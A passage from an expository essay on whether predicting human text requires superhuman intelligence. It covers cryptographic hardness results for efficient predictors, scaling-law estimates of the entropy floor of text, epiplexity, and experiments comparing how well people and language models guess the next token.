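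Arnon and colleagues prove that an efficient program can imitate a source closely, one token at a time, if and only if the gap between the source's next-block pseudoentropy and its true entropy is small. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which for a language model is the excess loss. The proof builds on work from 2012 by Vadhan and Zheng. The theorem applies even to programs designed with complete knowledge of the source, so better training or more data can't overcome the limit.

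### The cost of a writer's private choices

The person who writes "N = p × q" has an advantage over the predictor because they chose the primes before writing N. Arnon and colleagues also calculated how much such private information can help. If an efficient program writes text while keeping k bits of private notes, a program without notes can imitate it closely, but may have to be about 2^k times as large. At each step, the imitating program has to estimate from the text alone what the notes probably contain.

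For the detective story with twenty hidden yes-or-no facts, the factor is about a million, which is large but feasible, and for a 128-bit key it is 3 × 10³⁸. A predictor may find a shortcut in a particular case, but the researchers show that methods which estimate the notes by sampling can't avoid the factor in general. With a pseudorandom generator, for example, a program that doesn't store the seed apparently has to search all possible seeds. People have far more than 128 bits of private information when they write, so the theorem doesn't give a useful upper limit on the computation needed to predict them. The amount needed depends on how they use that information, because each of a novelist's clues reveals a little about the culprit, while a good cipher reveals nothing useful about the key.

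Part of the difficulty comes from writing in a fixed order. The researchers also consider models that can insert a token anywhere in the text. Such a model could write the factors first and then insert their product in front of them. The same method works for any one-way function f if the text is f(x) followed by x. No fixed order works for the output of a pseudorandom generator, but the researchers constructed a special generator whose output a model can produce by inserting bits at random positions.

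These theorems limit imitation by models that can't make hidden notes. A chatbot that can write such notes before its answer could choose two primes in them, then print their product followed by the factors. This wouldn't help it predict human text, because somebody else has always chosen the primes.

### Text that compresses well but is hard to predict

Mazor and colleagues give an example of text that compresses perfectly but is hard to predict. If one-way functions exist, every efficient next-token model has an excess loss on this text that grows in proportion to the text's length.

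Their source writes a pseudorandom string followed by the seed that produced it. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and the string has 2,000. The compressor stores only the seed, and the decompressor regenerates the string from it. A predictor has to predict the string before the seed, so it loses about 2,000 bits on the string alone, which is 1,000 more than the entropy of the whole text.

The paper also proves that a compressor does yield a good predictor if it preserves alphabetical order. Texts with the same opening are next to each other in alphabetical order, so their codes are too. Two binary searches find where this group of codes begins and ends. The share of random codes that fall within the group gives the probability of the opening, and dividing the share for "the cat sat" by the share for "the cat" gives the probability that "sat" comes next. A compressor that stores only the seed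 scrambles the order, so this method doesn't work for it.

Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse, that if no one-way functions existed, even in a slightly weaker sense of the term, any efficient compressor that came close to the entropy would yield a nearly optimal predictor. So whether good compression always makes good prediction possible depends on whether cryptography is possible. Whether or not it is, next-block pseudoentropy measured bit by bit is within two bits of the smallest average size to which an efficient order-preserving compressor can reduce the text.

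### Good predictors that training cannot find

In all the examples so far, no good efficient predictor exists, assuming the cryptography is secure. In other cases, one exists but no efficient training method could find it. Suppose a website ends every page with a code calculated from the page's text and a secret 256-bit key that is the same for every page. A small, fast program with the key built in could predict every code perfectly. But if the codes are secure, nobody can work out the key from the pages, however many they collect, so training would never produce this program.

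Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, prove a similar result for finite automata. These are simple machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one symbol at a time and either accept or reject it. A learner sees accepted strings and has to work out the automaton's rules. It gets more help than a language model does, because labels at every position show which symbols could come next in an accepted string and whether the string so far would be accepted.

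Some rules are very easy to learn from such labels. If the rule is that the second bit must be 1 and the fourth must be 0, a single string is enough, because its labels show that no other values are allowed in those positions. To prove that other rules are hard to learn, the researchers took automata that accept or reject strings of N bits and added one more bit at the end. The new automaton always accepts a final 1, but it accepts a final 0 only if the old one accepted the first N bits. Both symbols are possible at every position before the final bit, so only the last set of labels contains information, and it shows only whether the original automaton accepts the first N bits. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had already proved in 1994 that learning certain automata from such yes-or-no answers is as hard as breaking RSA encryption.

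We can express this as log loss. Suppose that the old automaton accepts half of the strings and that the writer picks the final bit at random from those allowed. A predictor that knows the rule has a loss of 0 bits on half of the final bits and 1 bit on the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. A predictor that doesn't know the rule does best by giving 1 a probability of 0.75, which results in an average loss of 0.81 bits. A small, fast program could therefore save an average of 0.31 bits per string, but if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can find a program that reliably does so.

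The result also covers neural networks, because it holds whatever form the learner's predictor takes. The researchers had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that efficient learning was possible in this setting, but they now describe that claim as incorrect. The proof concerns the hardest automata, which resemble cryptographic devices, and doesn't imply that the grammar of English or the habits of a particular author are hard to learn.

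### What training gains from such text

If the population of text includes ciphertexts or hashes followed by their inputs, these results strongly support the first version of the claim, about the calibrated ideal predictor. Its predictions would amount to breaking ciphers and inverting hash functions, which no human expert can do and, if the assumptions hold, no possible mind could do. Web pages do contain encrypted messages and file hashes. However, some text that looks cryptographic gives the ideal predictor only a small advantage. A page with an RSA public key, for example, contains N but normally not p or q, so the advantage is only about 20 bits.

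These results give much less support to the claim about the best efficient predictor. An efficient predictor gets its lowest loss on secure ciphertext by treating the text as noise, which a very simple program can do. As in encrypted rock-paper-scissors, gradually becoming smarter can't lower a model's loss on this text, even though the text may account for a large part of the difference between the model's loss and the true entropy.

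A model may learn very little from training even when the calculation is feasible. If a page shows a password followed by its SHA-256 hash, a predictor can reduce its loss by 256 bits by computing the hash. The method is public and needs only a few thousand elementary operations. But a network that makes one mistake in the middle will produce a string that looks unrelated to the real hash, so its loss will be no better than if it had guessed. Training works by small improvements, and here they don't lower the loss until the whole calculation is correct.

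Each improvement helps a little in predicting the doctors' case histories or Stockfish's games, but cryptographers design their functions so that partial knowledge is useless. The theorems show that some texts are easy to write and infeasible to predict, but not how much of ordinary human writing resembles them.

### Assumptions that nobody has proved

Every negative result in this section assumes that some problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. Which problems are hard also depends on the type of computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently. A predictor running on one could therefore predict p in "N = p × q" with almost no loss, although no existing quantum computer is nearly powerful enough.

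Even on ordinary computers, it became feasible to factor larger numbers during 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 processors running throughout. A page announcing such a result contains a number followed by its factors, like the line we started with, and an ideal predictor would have predicted the factors once it was given the number.

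In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Each of these keys is the product of two 512-bit primes. The N in the earlier example has about 2,048 bits, and keys of that size remain secure.

Recent results also challenge other assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects systems in use. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that on 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography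 that is in use, though without an immediate and widespread threat. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its newer standards for resisting quantum computers and urges a faster move to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but did not name the affected algorithms. If the weaknesses make some ciphertext easier to predict, the lowest loss an efficient predictor could reach on it was always lower than cryptographers had thought. Text that every expert regards as noise may contain regularities that a better mathematician could find and use, so the best efficient predictor might have to be a superhuman codebreaker. But researchers found these weaknesses by using models to study cryptography, and nothing suggests that a model would find them by trying to predict ciphertext.

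## Estimates of how much of human text cannot be predicted at all

An ideal predictor could decipher encrypted text, even though it looks like noise. But ordinary writing also contains real noise, which no predictor can remove. People who doubt that prediction leads to superhuman ability often argue that this noise accounts for most of the loss today's models still have. If they are right, a smarter predictor could reduce that loss only a little.

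### Wording, private facts and chance

Some of the noise comes from free choices of wording. If a writer uses "big" and "large" equally often and nothing in the context favours either, even a perfect predictor loses one bit on the choice. The loss can be much larger for private facts. If 1,000 cities are equally likely to follow "I'm flying home for Christmas to", a predictor loses about ten bits on a name the writer already knows. Other text reports chance events, such as winning lottery numbers. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) mentions informal speech and personal accounts of unknown events as especially hard to predict, while many native speakers can recite proverbs and famous works from memory.

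In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models* (2024), Remeli, Hardt and Williamson studied more than 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. They found that individual users' posts remained surprisingly hard to predict, even for models trained further on tweets, and that much of the uncertainty came from hashtags and mentions of other accounts. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) had estimated the uncertainty in a typical user's posts at about 6.6 bits per word, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely words.

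*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues formally that part of the entropy is subjective, and that larger models, more training data and additional context cannot remove it. It therefore concludes that a company that needs a lower loss than this allows should redefine the task. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how large the subjective part is for human writing.

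### How the entropy depends on what the predictor sees

A text has no entropy by itself, only relative to the information a predictor may use. If Y is the next token, X the text so far and Z some extra information, then

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y when X is already known. On average, extra information never makes an ideal predictor worse, and it helps whenever it is relevant. An old email that names the writer's home town removes nearly all of the ten bits in the Christmas example. The date helps too, because "Merry" is much more likely to start a message in December than in June.

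Remeli and colleagues found that models predicted posts significantly better when they could see the same user's earlier posts. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's predictions of a user's comments were still improving after 29 earlier comments, though the paper measured the quality of the predicted comments, not log loss.

Longer context also gives a predictor more information. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four language models on long web pages. The loss per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, a hundred times what Shannon's subjects could see in his main experiment, and showed no sign of levelling off. The share of tokens that were almost certain grew with context. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to level off, but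 the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to poetry itself or to how much of it the models had trained on.

The entropy per character might even approach zero in very long texts. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit a curve in which uncertainty about the Nth character falls in proportion to 1/√N. The total uncertainty of a text would then grow in proportion to √N, so a text a hundred times as long would contain only ten times as much uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy falls much more slowly than data for short contexts would suggest, but they don't rule out that it keeps falling towards zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, which leaves the long-run behaviour open.

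Some text that looks like noise to a predictor with a short context is predictable from a longer one, though using the longer context can take more ability. Someone who sees only the previous ten words of a novel can't do much better than guess common phrases, but someone who has read the first 300 pages can use what they know about the characters.

### Estimating the floor from scaling laws

Researchers can't measure the entropy of human text directly, but they can train models of many sizes and estimate where the loss is heading. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, used the formula

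L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the measured losses. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero, leaving only E. According to the paper, E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".

The DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper by converting each point's colour back into a loss. They estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the smaller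 runs and got 1.91 or 1.89, depending on whether the fit minimised errors in the loss or in its logarithm.

These estimates of E differ by only about 12 per cent, but the resulting estimates of how far Chinchilla's loss was above E differ much more. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives an excess loss of 0.23 nats per token, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives 0.16, and the 2026 refit gives about 0.12. The estimated room for improvement has roughly halved, although no new models were trained to produce the later estimates.

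*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on tests of models on web pages collected in August 2026. The researchers measured loss per byte, which for English prose is nearly the same as loss per character. Their best estimate of the floor is 0.317 nats (0.46 bits) per byte. The fit allowed a range of 0.260 to 0.352 nats, but they had to cut off the top of it because the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base already had a loss of 0.334.

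The central estimate is that about 95 per cent of DeepSeek's loss on these pages is irreducible, with a range of 78 to 100 per cent. This supports the view that most of the remaining loss is noise, provided that the fitted floor is the text's entropy.

### Why the fitted floor may not be the entropy

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. *Entropy of Ukrainian* gives an extreme example. Lapa, a model with 12 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.73 bits per character, and its tokens averaged 5.67 characters. Qwen3-8B had a loss of 0.91 bits per character, and its tokens averaged 2.03 characters. Lapa predicted the text better, yet its loss per token was 4.2 bits, compared with 1.8 for Qwen. We therefore can't compare values of E from different tokenizers until we convert them to loss per character or byte.

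The floor also depends on the choice of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the model GLM-4.5-Base on the 2026 pages and on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019. Its loss was 0.353 nats per byte on the new pages and 0.417 on the old ones. For some other comparisons on C4, they used an earlier floor estimate of 0.437, although GLM-4.5-Base and one other model they tested already had lower losses than that. The models may have seen some of the C4 pages in training, so this doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was too high, but it is a reason not to treat such estimates as hard limits.

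Even with the tokenizer and text fixed, E depends on the assumed curve. Suppose three models, each ten times as large as the one before, have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25. If k counts the tenfold increases, both of these formulas fit perfectly:

L = 2 + 1/2ᵏ

L = 1.5 + 3/(k + 2)

The first curve is a power law in model size, like the Chinchilla formula, and has a floor of 2. The second has a floor of 1.5. For the next model, they predict losses of 2.125 and 2.1, a difference that could easily be smaller than the measurement error.

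Researchers have the same problem with real data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula matches the data it was fitted to well, but its predictions get worse the more the training computation of the tested models exceeds that of the fitted ones. In *Skaling* (2026), a rival formula extrapolates better in most tests. Estimating E from the rest of the curve is also circular. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out of the fit changes the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two, while isolating the exponent first requires an extremely accurate E.

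The most serious problem is that E includes anything the models never learn, whether or not it is random, and more data of the same kind can't solve this. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row determines the answer, so the true entropy is zero. Under one rule, called rule 30, the models made no progress. Anyone extrapolating from their flat loss curves would classify the whole answer as noise, although a program of a few lines computes it exactly.

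If E were the entropy, researchers would get the same value on the same text with any kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right, and also describes E as the entropy of the process that generated the data. But even if both kinds of model gave the same value, that would be only weak evidence that E is the entropy, since both might miss the same structure.

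### The floor in bits per character

The original Chinchilla estimate of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits. English tokens average four to five characters, so this is between 0.49 and 0.61 bits per character. The best compression result described earlier, tufazip's on a gigabyte of Wikipedia, is 0.84 bits per character. That program starts without any information about English, its size counts towards the result, and the file is full of formatting codes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much better prediction could become.

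Programs that start with a trained language model compress ordinary prose much better. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) used a small language model to compress *Alice in Wonderland* to 0.918 bits per character, compared with 1.63 for cmix, a leading program without one. The book was probably in the model's training data, and the compressed size excludes the model's roughly 500 megabytes of parameters.

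DeepSeek's loss on the 2026 web pages corresponds to 0.48 bits per byte, again without counting the size of the model, which is slightly below the whole converted Chinchilla range. The texts are different, so DeepSeek hasn't broken a theoretical limit, but clearly neither 1.69 nats per token nor Shannon's figure of roughly one bit per letter is a constant of the English language. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* tries to derive Shannon's figure from the way texts divide into smaller and smaller units of meaning.

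### Separating structure from noise

A loss tells us how unpredictable a text still looks to a model, but not how much the model had to learn to get there. A model can reach a loss of one bit per flip on fair coins immediately, while reaching one bit per character on English takes a lot of learning. Finzi and colleagues define a quantity for what is learned, called epiplexity. It is the length of the program they use to define time-bounded entropy, which has the smallest total of length and expected loss within a time limit:

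S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Here P* is that program, X is the whole dataset, T is the time limit and E[…] means the average. Pseudorandom text has almost no epiplexity, because the best efficient program models it as random coin flips.

The cellular automata show that noise and structure can vary separately. Rule 15 produces simple patterns that models learned quickly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. Rule 30 produces patterns with high entropy and no measurable structure. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly understandable patterns. The models' loss on these kept falling as training continued, and epiplexity was high.

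Epiplexity is also relevant to the idea that a model of human text can't contain more than the people who wrote it. Finzi and colleagues discuss a version of that idea and argue that a predictor with limited time may need to learn *more* structure than the generator contains. Their main example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

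Suppose a text shows a starting board and then the board a thousand steps later. A predictor with enough time needs only a short program that applies the rule a thousand times, but one with less time has to find shortcuts. It can learn to recognise gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the board, blocks that stay still, and "guns" that keep producing gliders, as well as how fast these objects move and what happens when they collide. None of these objects is part of the rule, and the larger the board, the more of them are worth knowing. The best program for a predictor short of time is therefore longer than the program that generated the boards.

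The researchers found this effect in an experiment with rule 54, though they haven't proved that the Game of Life satisfies their formal definition of it. One model had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more patterns. Past a certain threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because that model had found the simple rule.

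As in the earlier results on memory, the predictor needs something the generator lacks, but this extra knowledge isn't a sign of greater power. The hurried predictor learns about gliders because it can't do the full calculation, and it predicts less accurately than a predictor that can. Every realistic predictor of human text is in the same position, because nobody can fully simulate a writer's brain and surroundings. It needs general knowledge of personalities, arguments and professions, some of which the writers themselves may never have put into words. How much of this knowledge would be superhuman is a separate question.

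### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler method, they record the loss on each batch of data before the model learns from it, then add up how far these losses are above the final loss. This sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. It is zero if the loss never falls, small if the loss falls quickly, and large if the model keeps improving for a long time.

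This method is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method, which is two to ten times slower, trains a second model on text written by the first and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure. With the more rigorous method, the researchers found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small photographs, where more than 99 per cent of the information was random.

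The simpler method can also use a scaling law instead of a new training run. For a very large model trained once on D tokens, the area is

S = b/(1 − b) × B × D^(1−b)

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a trillion tokens contain about 70 billion bits of structure, or roughly nine gigabytes. The time-bounded entropy is about 2.7 trillion bits, nearly forty times as much. So even if almost all the information in human text is noise, the rest would fill thousands of books.

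Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure, not what the structure is about. They trained some models on chess games with the final board written after the moves, and others on games with the board written first. Putting the board first made the text harder to predict and raised its epiplexity. After further training, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models that had seen the board first were better at judging which side was ahead.

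### What noise leaves for intelligence to gain

A positive entropy floor doesn't limit how intelligent an ideal predictor has to be. Suppose someone adds the result of a coin flip after each line of a page of difficult mathematics. The entropy rises by one bit per line, but the predictor still needs the same mathematics to predict the rest, and getting the mathematics wrong adds just as much to its loss as before. A floor of zero wouldn't prove that the text is demanding either. For example, a list of the days of the week is fully predictable to anyone who knows their order.

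Noise limits how well any intelligence can predict some tokens, such as a lottery number or a stranger's home town that nothing in the earlier text hints at. The reply is therefore right about many of the examples people use to make perfect prediction sound impressive.

It is less convincing as a claim that little is left to learn. On the central estimate, DeepSeek's excess loss on the 2026 pages is 0.024 bits per byte. Over 550,000 characters, about the length of the detective novel discussed earlier, that adds up to about 13,000 bits, whereas naming the murderer among eight suspects takes only three bits.

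The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether superhuman reasoning would reduce any of the excess. A standard error of 0.03 nats per token amounts to about 43,000 bits per million tokens. The rare, difficult derivations in the earlier example add only ten bits per million tokens to the loss of a model that can't do them. Researchers would miss such a failure even if they measured E a thousand times more precisely, and if none of the models they fitted could do the derivations, the added loss would be counted as part of E.

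## Experiments comparing people and models at guessing the next word

Even if we can't tell how far a model's loss is above the entropy, we can test whether it is below a person's by having people and models predict the same text. Mahoney and Branwen both treated human-level prediction as a milestone toward intelligence. When researchers ran such a comparison, people predicted worse than models that could hardly write a coherent page.

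### A guessing game on web pages

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, players saw part of a web page and guessed the single most likely next token. After each guess, they saw the right token and guessed the next one. The 60 players, who were paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses in total. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the experiment, and the rest came from a Facebook group.

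The players were right 29 per cent of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same pages. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, outscored every player. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post that first described the game, had reported 49 per cent for GPT-3. In that version, one player, who made only 70 guesses, had beaten the smallest model.

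In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) had people guess each word of a podcast story. People guessed right 28 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-2 did so 36 per cent of the time. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6 per cent of the time.

### Getting probabilities out of people

Log loss takes into account how confident the predictor was, which a count of correct guesses ignores. But nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In their second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people the opening of a web page, up to 120 tokens long, and two candidates for the next token. One was the real token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The players estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one,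 choosing from eleven options ranging from 1 to 99 per cent.

Such comparisons are enough to work out a probability. If y is the real token and r(x, y) is how many times as likely as y a person considers x, then

P(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

where the sum covers every token, including y itself. For example, if only three tokens were possible, and someone considered the second half as likely as the real one and the third a quarter as likely, the real token would have a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 per cent. The researchers couldn't ask about every x, so they used the ones that GPT-2 small happened to produce and reweighted the answers to correct for this. They also pooled answers from different players, which assumes that everyone has the same probabilities.

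The wrong candidates came from GPT-2, so a player who thinks that GPT-2's tokens look just like real ones should always answer 50 per cent, and the researchers would learn nothing about what that player expects the text to say. To avoid this, the researchers multiplied the score for each round by the probability that GPT-2 had given to the real token. Let g be GPT-2's probabilities and h the player's. For the player, the chance that x is real and y is GPT-2's candidate is proportional to h(x)g(y), and multiplying by the weight g(x) gives h(x)g(x)g(y). The opposite case gives h(y)g(x)g(y). The factor g(x)g(y) cancels, so a player gets the best expected score by answering h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever they believe about GPT-2.

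The researchers estimated from 1,640 comparisons that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. According to the original post, people did worse than even a two-layer toy model.

The estimate of human perplexity is much less reliable than the count of correct guesses. With only a few comparisons per page, the method tends to underestimate perplexity, which makes people look better at prediction than they are. But some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the eleven options could prevent them from expressing what they knew. If someone were certain of the next token but gave each of the 50,000 others the lowest option, 1 per cent, the formula would give the right token a probability of only 0.2 per cent, a loss of nearly nine bits. In practice, the sampling rarely picked such unlikely tokens, and the researchers also tested models after rounding the models' answers to the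 same eleven options. They still think human perplexity was high partly because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

### Practice, tokens and reading

It may be unfair to call a model superhuman at guessing tokens because it beats people who have played for an hour. Go programs earned that description by beating professionals who had trained for years, and nobody guesses tokens professionally. Shlegeris and colleagues reply that players didn't improve quickly with practice. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Some of the players were highly motivated colleagues. The researchers accept that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but consider it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger models. This seems right, although five hours of practice is too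 little to show what years of training would do.

Tokens are also an unnatural unit for people. A player who correctly guesses "carpet" gets no credit if the model's vocabulary splits the word into "car" and "pet". The website rejected entries that weren't tokens, and the researchers left out the 6.3 per cent of questions whose answers players couldn't enter, such as line breaks. For the 2024 revision, they also compared scores on whole words only, which made up 62 per cent of the tokens. This narrowed the gap considerably, so part of the original gap may have come from the game's format. But the filter also removed many rare names, which tokenizers usually split and models know better than people do, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to tokens.

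The models were trained on far more text than the players had read, perhaps including some of the test pages. To check whether memorised pages mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues tested models on a different collection of text. GPT-Neo-1.3B was right 54.5 per cent of the time on passages from its training data and 54.7 per cent on passages kept out of it, so memorisation can't explain its lead. The breadth of its training data probably explains a lot of it. That advantage is fair in a test of how well a system can predict, though it would be unfair in a contest over who learns more from each page, which people would win easily. The claim about perfect prediction says that a predictor needs, among other things, to know more than any one person.

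Another objection is that the game tests only what people can report. People's brains might anticipate words better than their guesses show, and typing a guess is a different task from reading. The experiments can't rule this out, but studies of reading speed provide some evidence about it.

### Why earlier estimates put people ahead

Before these experiments, a widely repeated comparison put human perplexity at about 12 per word and GPT-3's at 20.5. It came from a 2020 presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who took the human figure from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and others. In that study, people rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human" instead of predicting words. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings of sentences from several weak models to those models' perplexities, then extended it far beyond the best model to estimate human perplexity. Shlegeris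 and colleagues reject the result mainly because of this extrapolation. They consider it a smaller problem that the human and GPT-3 figures came from different texts.

OpenAI had given an even lower human perplexity, about 1 to 2, for LAMBADA, a test of passages whose last word people can guess only from the broader context. OpenAI cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess based on how the test was built. Even if the figure is right, it applies to words selected because people can guess them.

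Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is harder to dismiss. At 4.5 characters per token, it corresponds to a perplexity between about 7 and 60, which the original post says is inconsistent with its own results. The post suggests that Shannon's subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver, may have been better or more practised, and notes that he used a different text. Shannon's method is also more favourable to people, because his subjects didn't have to state probabilities and so couldn't lose points for overconfidence.

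A much larger version of Shannon's game gave a higher figure. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, recruited people online to guess the next character. *Information Theory and Language*, an overview of the field, reports that 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses, which gave an estimate of about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 for the best trials. By the same conversion, these are perplexities of about 79 and 45 per token. The overview puts the neural models of the time at just above one bit per character.

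### Models since then

Newer models predict much better than GPT-3 and GPT-Neo. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on text published in July 2026, to reduce the risk that the text was in their training data. The best model overall, Gemma-4-31B, needed 0.60 bits per byte for news, 0.73 for English fiction and 0.48 for mathematics papers.

Small models have also improved. On Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, which used newer text in November 2026, SmolLM2-135M scored 0.93 bits per byte on BBC news. It is about the same size as the GPT-Neo model that beat every player in 2022. Nobody has measured people on these articles, so it would be unsafe to compare these scores directly with the 1.22 bits from the best trials of Shannon's game. But the difference is large, and Gemma's score is only about half of 1.22.

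### Filling in the blank

Psychologists have measured human prediction since the 1950s with the cloze task, in which people read the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia models with at least 100 human answers to each of 3,085 sentence openings. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", and the 2.8-billion-parameter model also ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest.

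Larger models generally ranked the answers more like people did, and their predictions depended less on which short word sequences are common. But all the models assigned too little probability to the answers people favoured. When three quarters of people gave the same word, the best-matching model typically assigned it a probability of about 25 per cent. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* had found the same weakness in three earlier models, especially for words such as nouns and verbs.

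Jacobs and Grobol think that the models are miscalibrated. That is true if the task is to predict what people say in a cloze experiment, but those answers needn't match what comes next in ordinary writing. Suppose a word follows some opening 40 per cent of the time, more often than any other word. If everyone gives their best guess, they will all choose that word and its cloze probability will be 100 per cent, while an ideal predictor of text would give it 40 per cent. A model could therefore disagree with people's answers because it predicts text better than they do.

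### Models that predict too well to explain reading

People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use reading times to study expectations without asking anyone to guess. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, tested whether cloze probabilities or GPT-2 small's probabilities better explained six sets of reading times. GPT-2's did better on four. One reason is that 40 to 90 answers per blank are too few to distinguish a slightly unlikely word from an extremely unlikely one. When the researchers estimated GPT-2's probabilities from equally few sampled words, those estimates explained reading times less well. This gives some support to the objection that people's guesses don't capture all of their expectations.

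But models' predictions have since moved away from readers' expectations. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. With more powerful models the relationship reversed, because readers slow down at words the models predict easily. So the models' advantage can't come only from asking people to type guesses on a website.

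Oh and Linzen attribute the divergence to two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory of the training data. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. By the age of 12, a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, and Llama 3's training text is about 150,000 times as long. A study of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the gap grew with model size. In another study, training on some biology and physics textbooks helped a model match readers who knew those subjects, but too much of it made the match worse.

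The second is short-term memory of the text. A transformer can look up any earlier word in its context, so it can predict a repeated passage almost perfectly, while people who have just read the passage can't. It can also keep track of the names of a large cast of characters in a Russian novel. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary, since most of it comes from existing reading data and not from experiments that vary what readers know or remember.

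If that is right, these models are superhuman at prediction mostly because they know more and forget less than people do, and neither advantage requires conclusions that a human expert couldn't reach.

### What it takes to beat people

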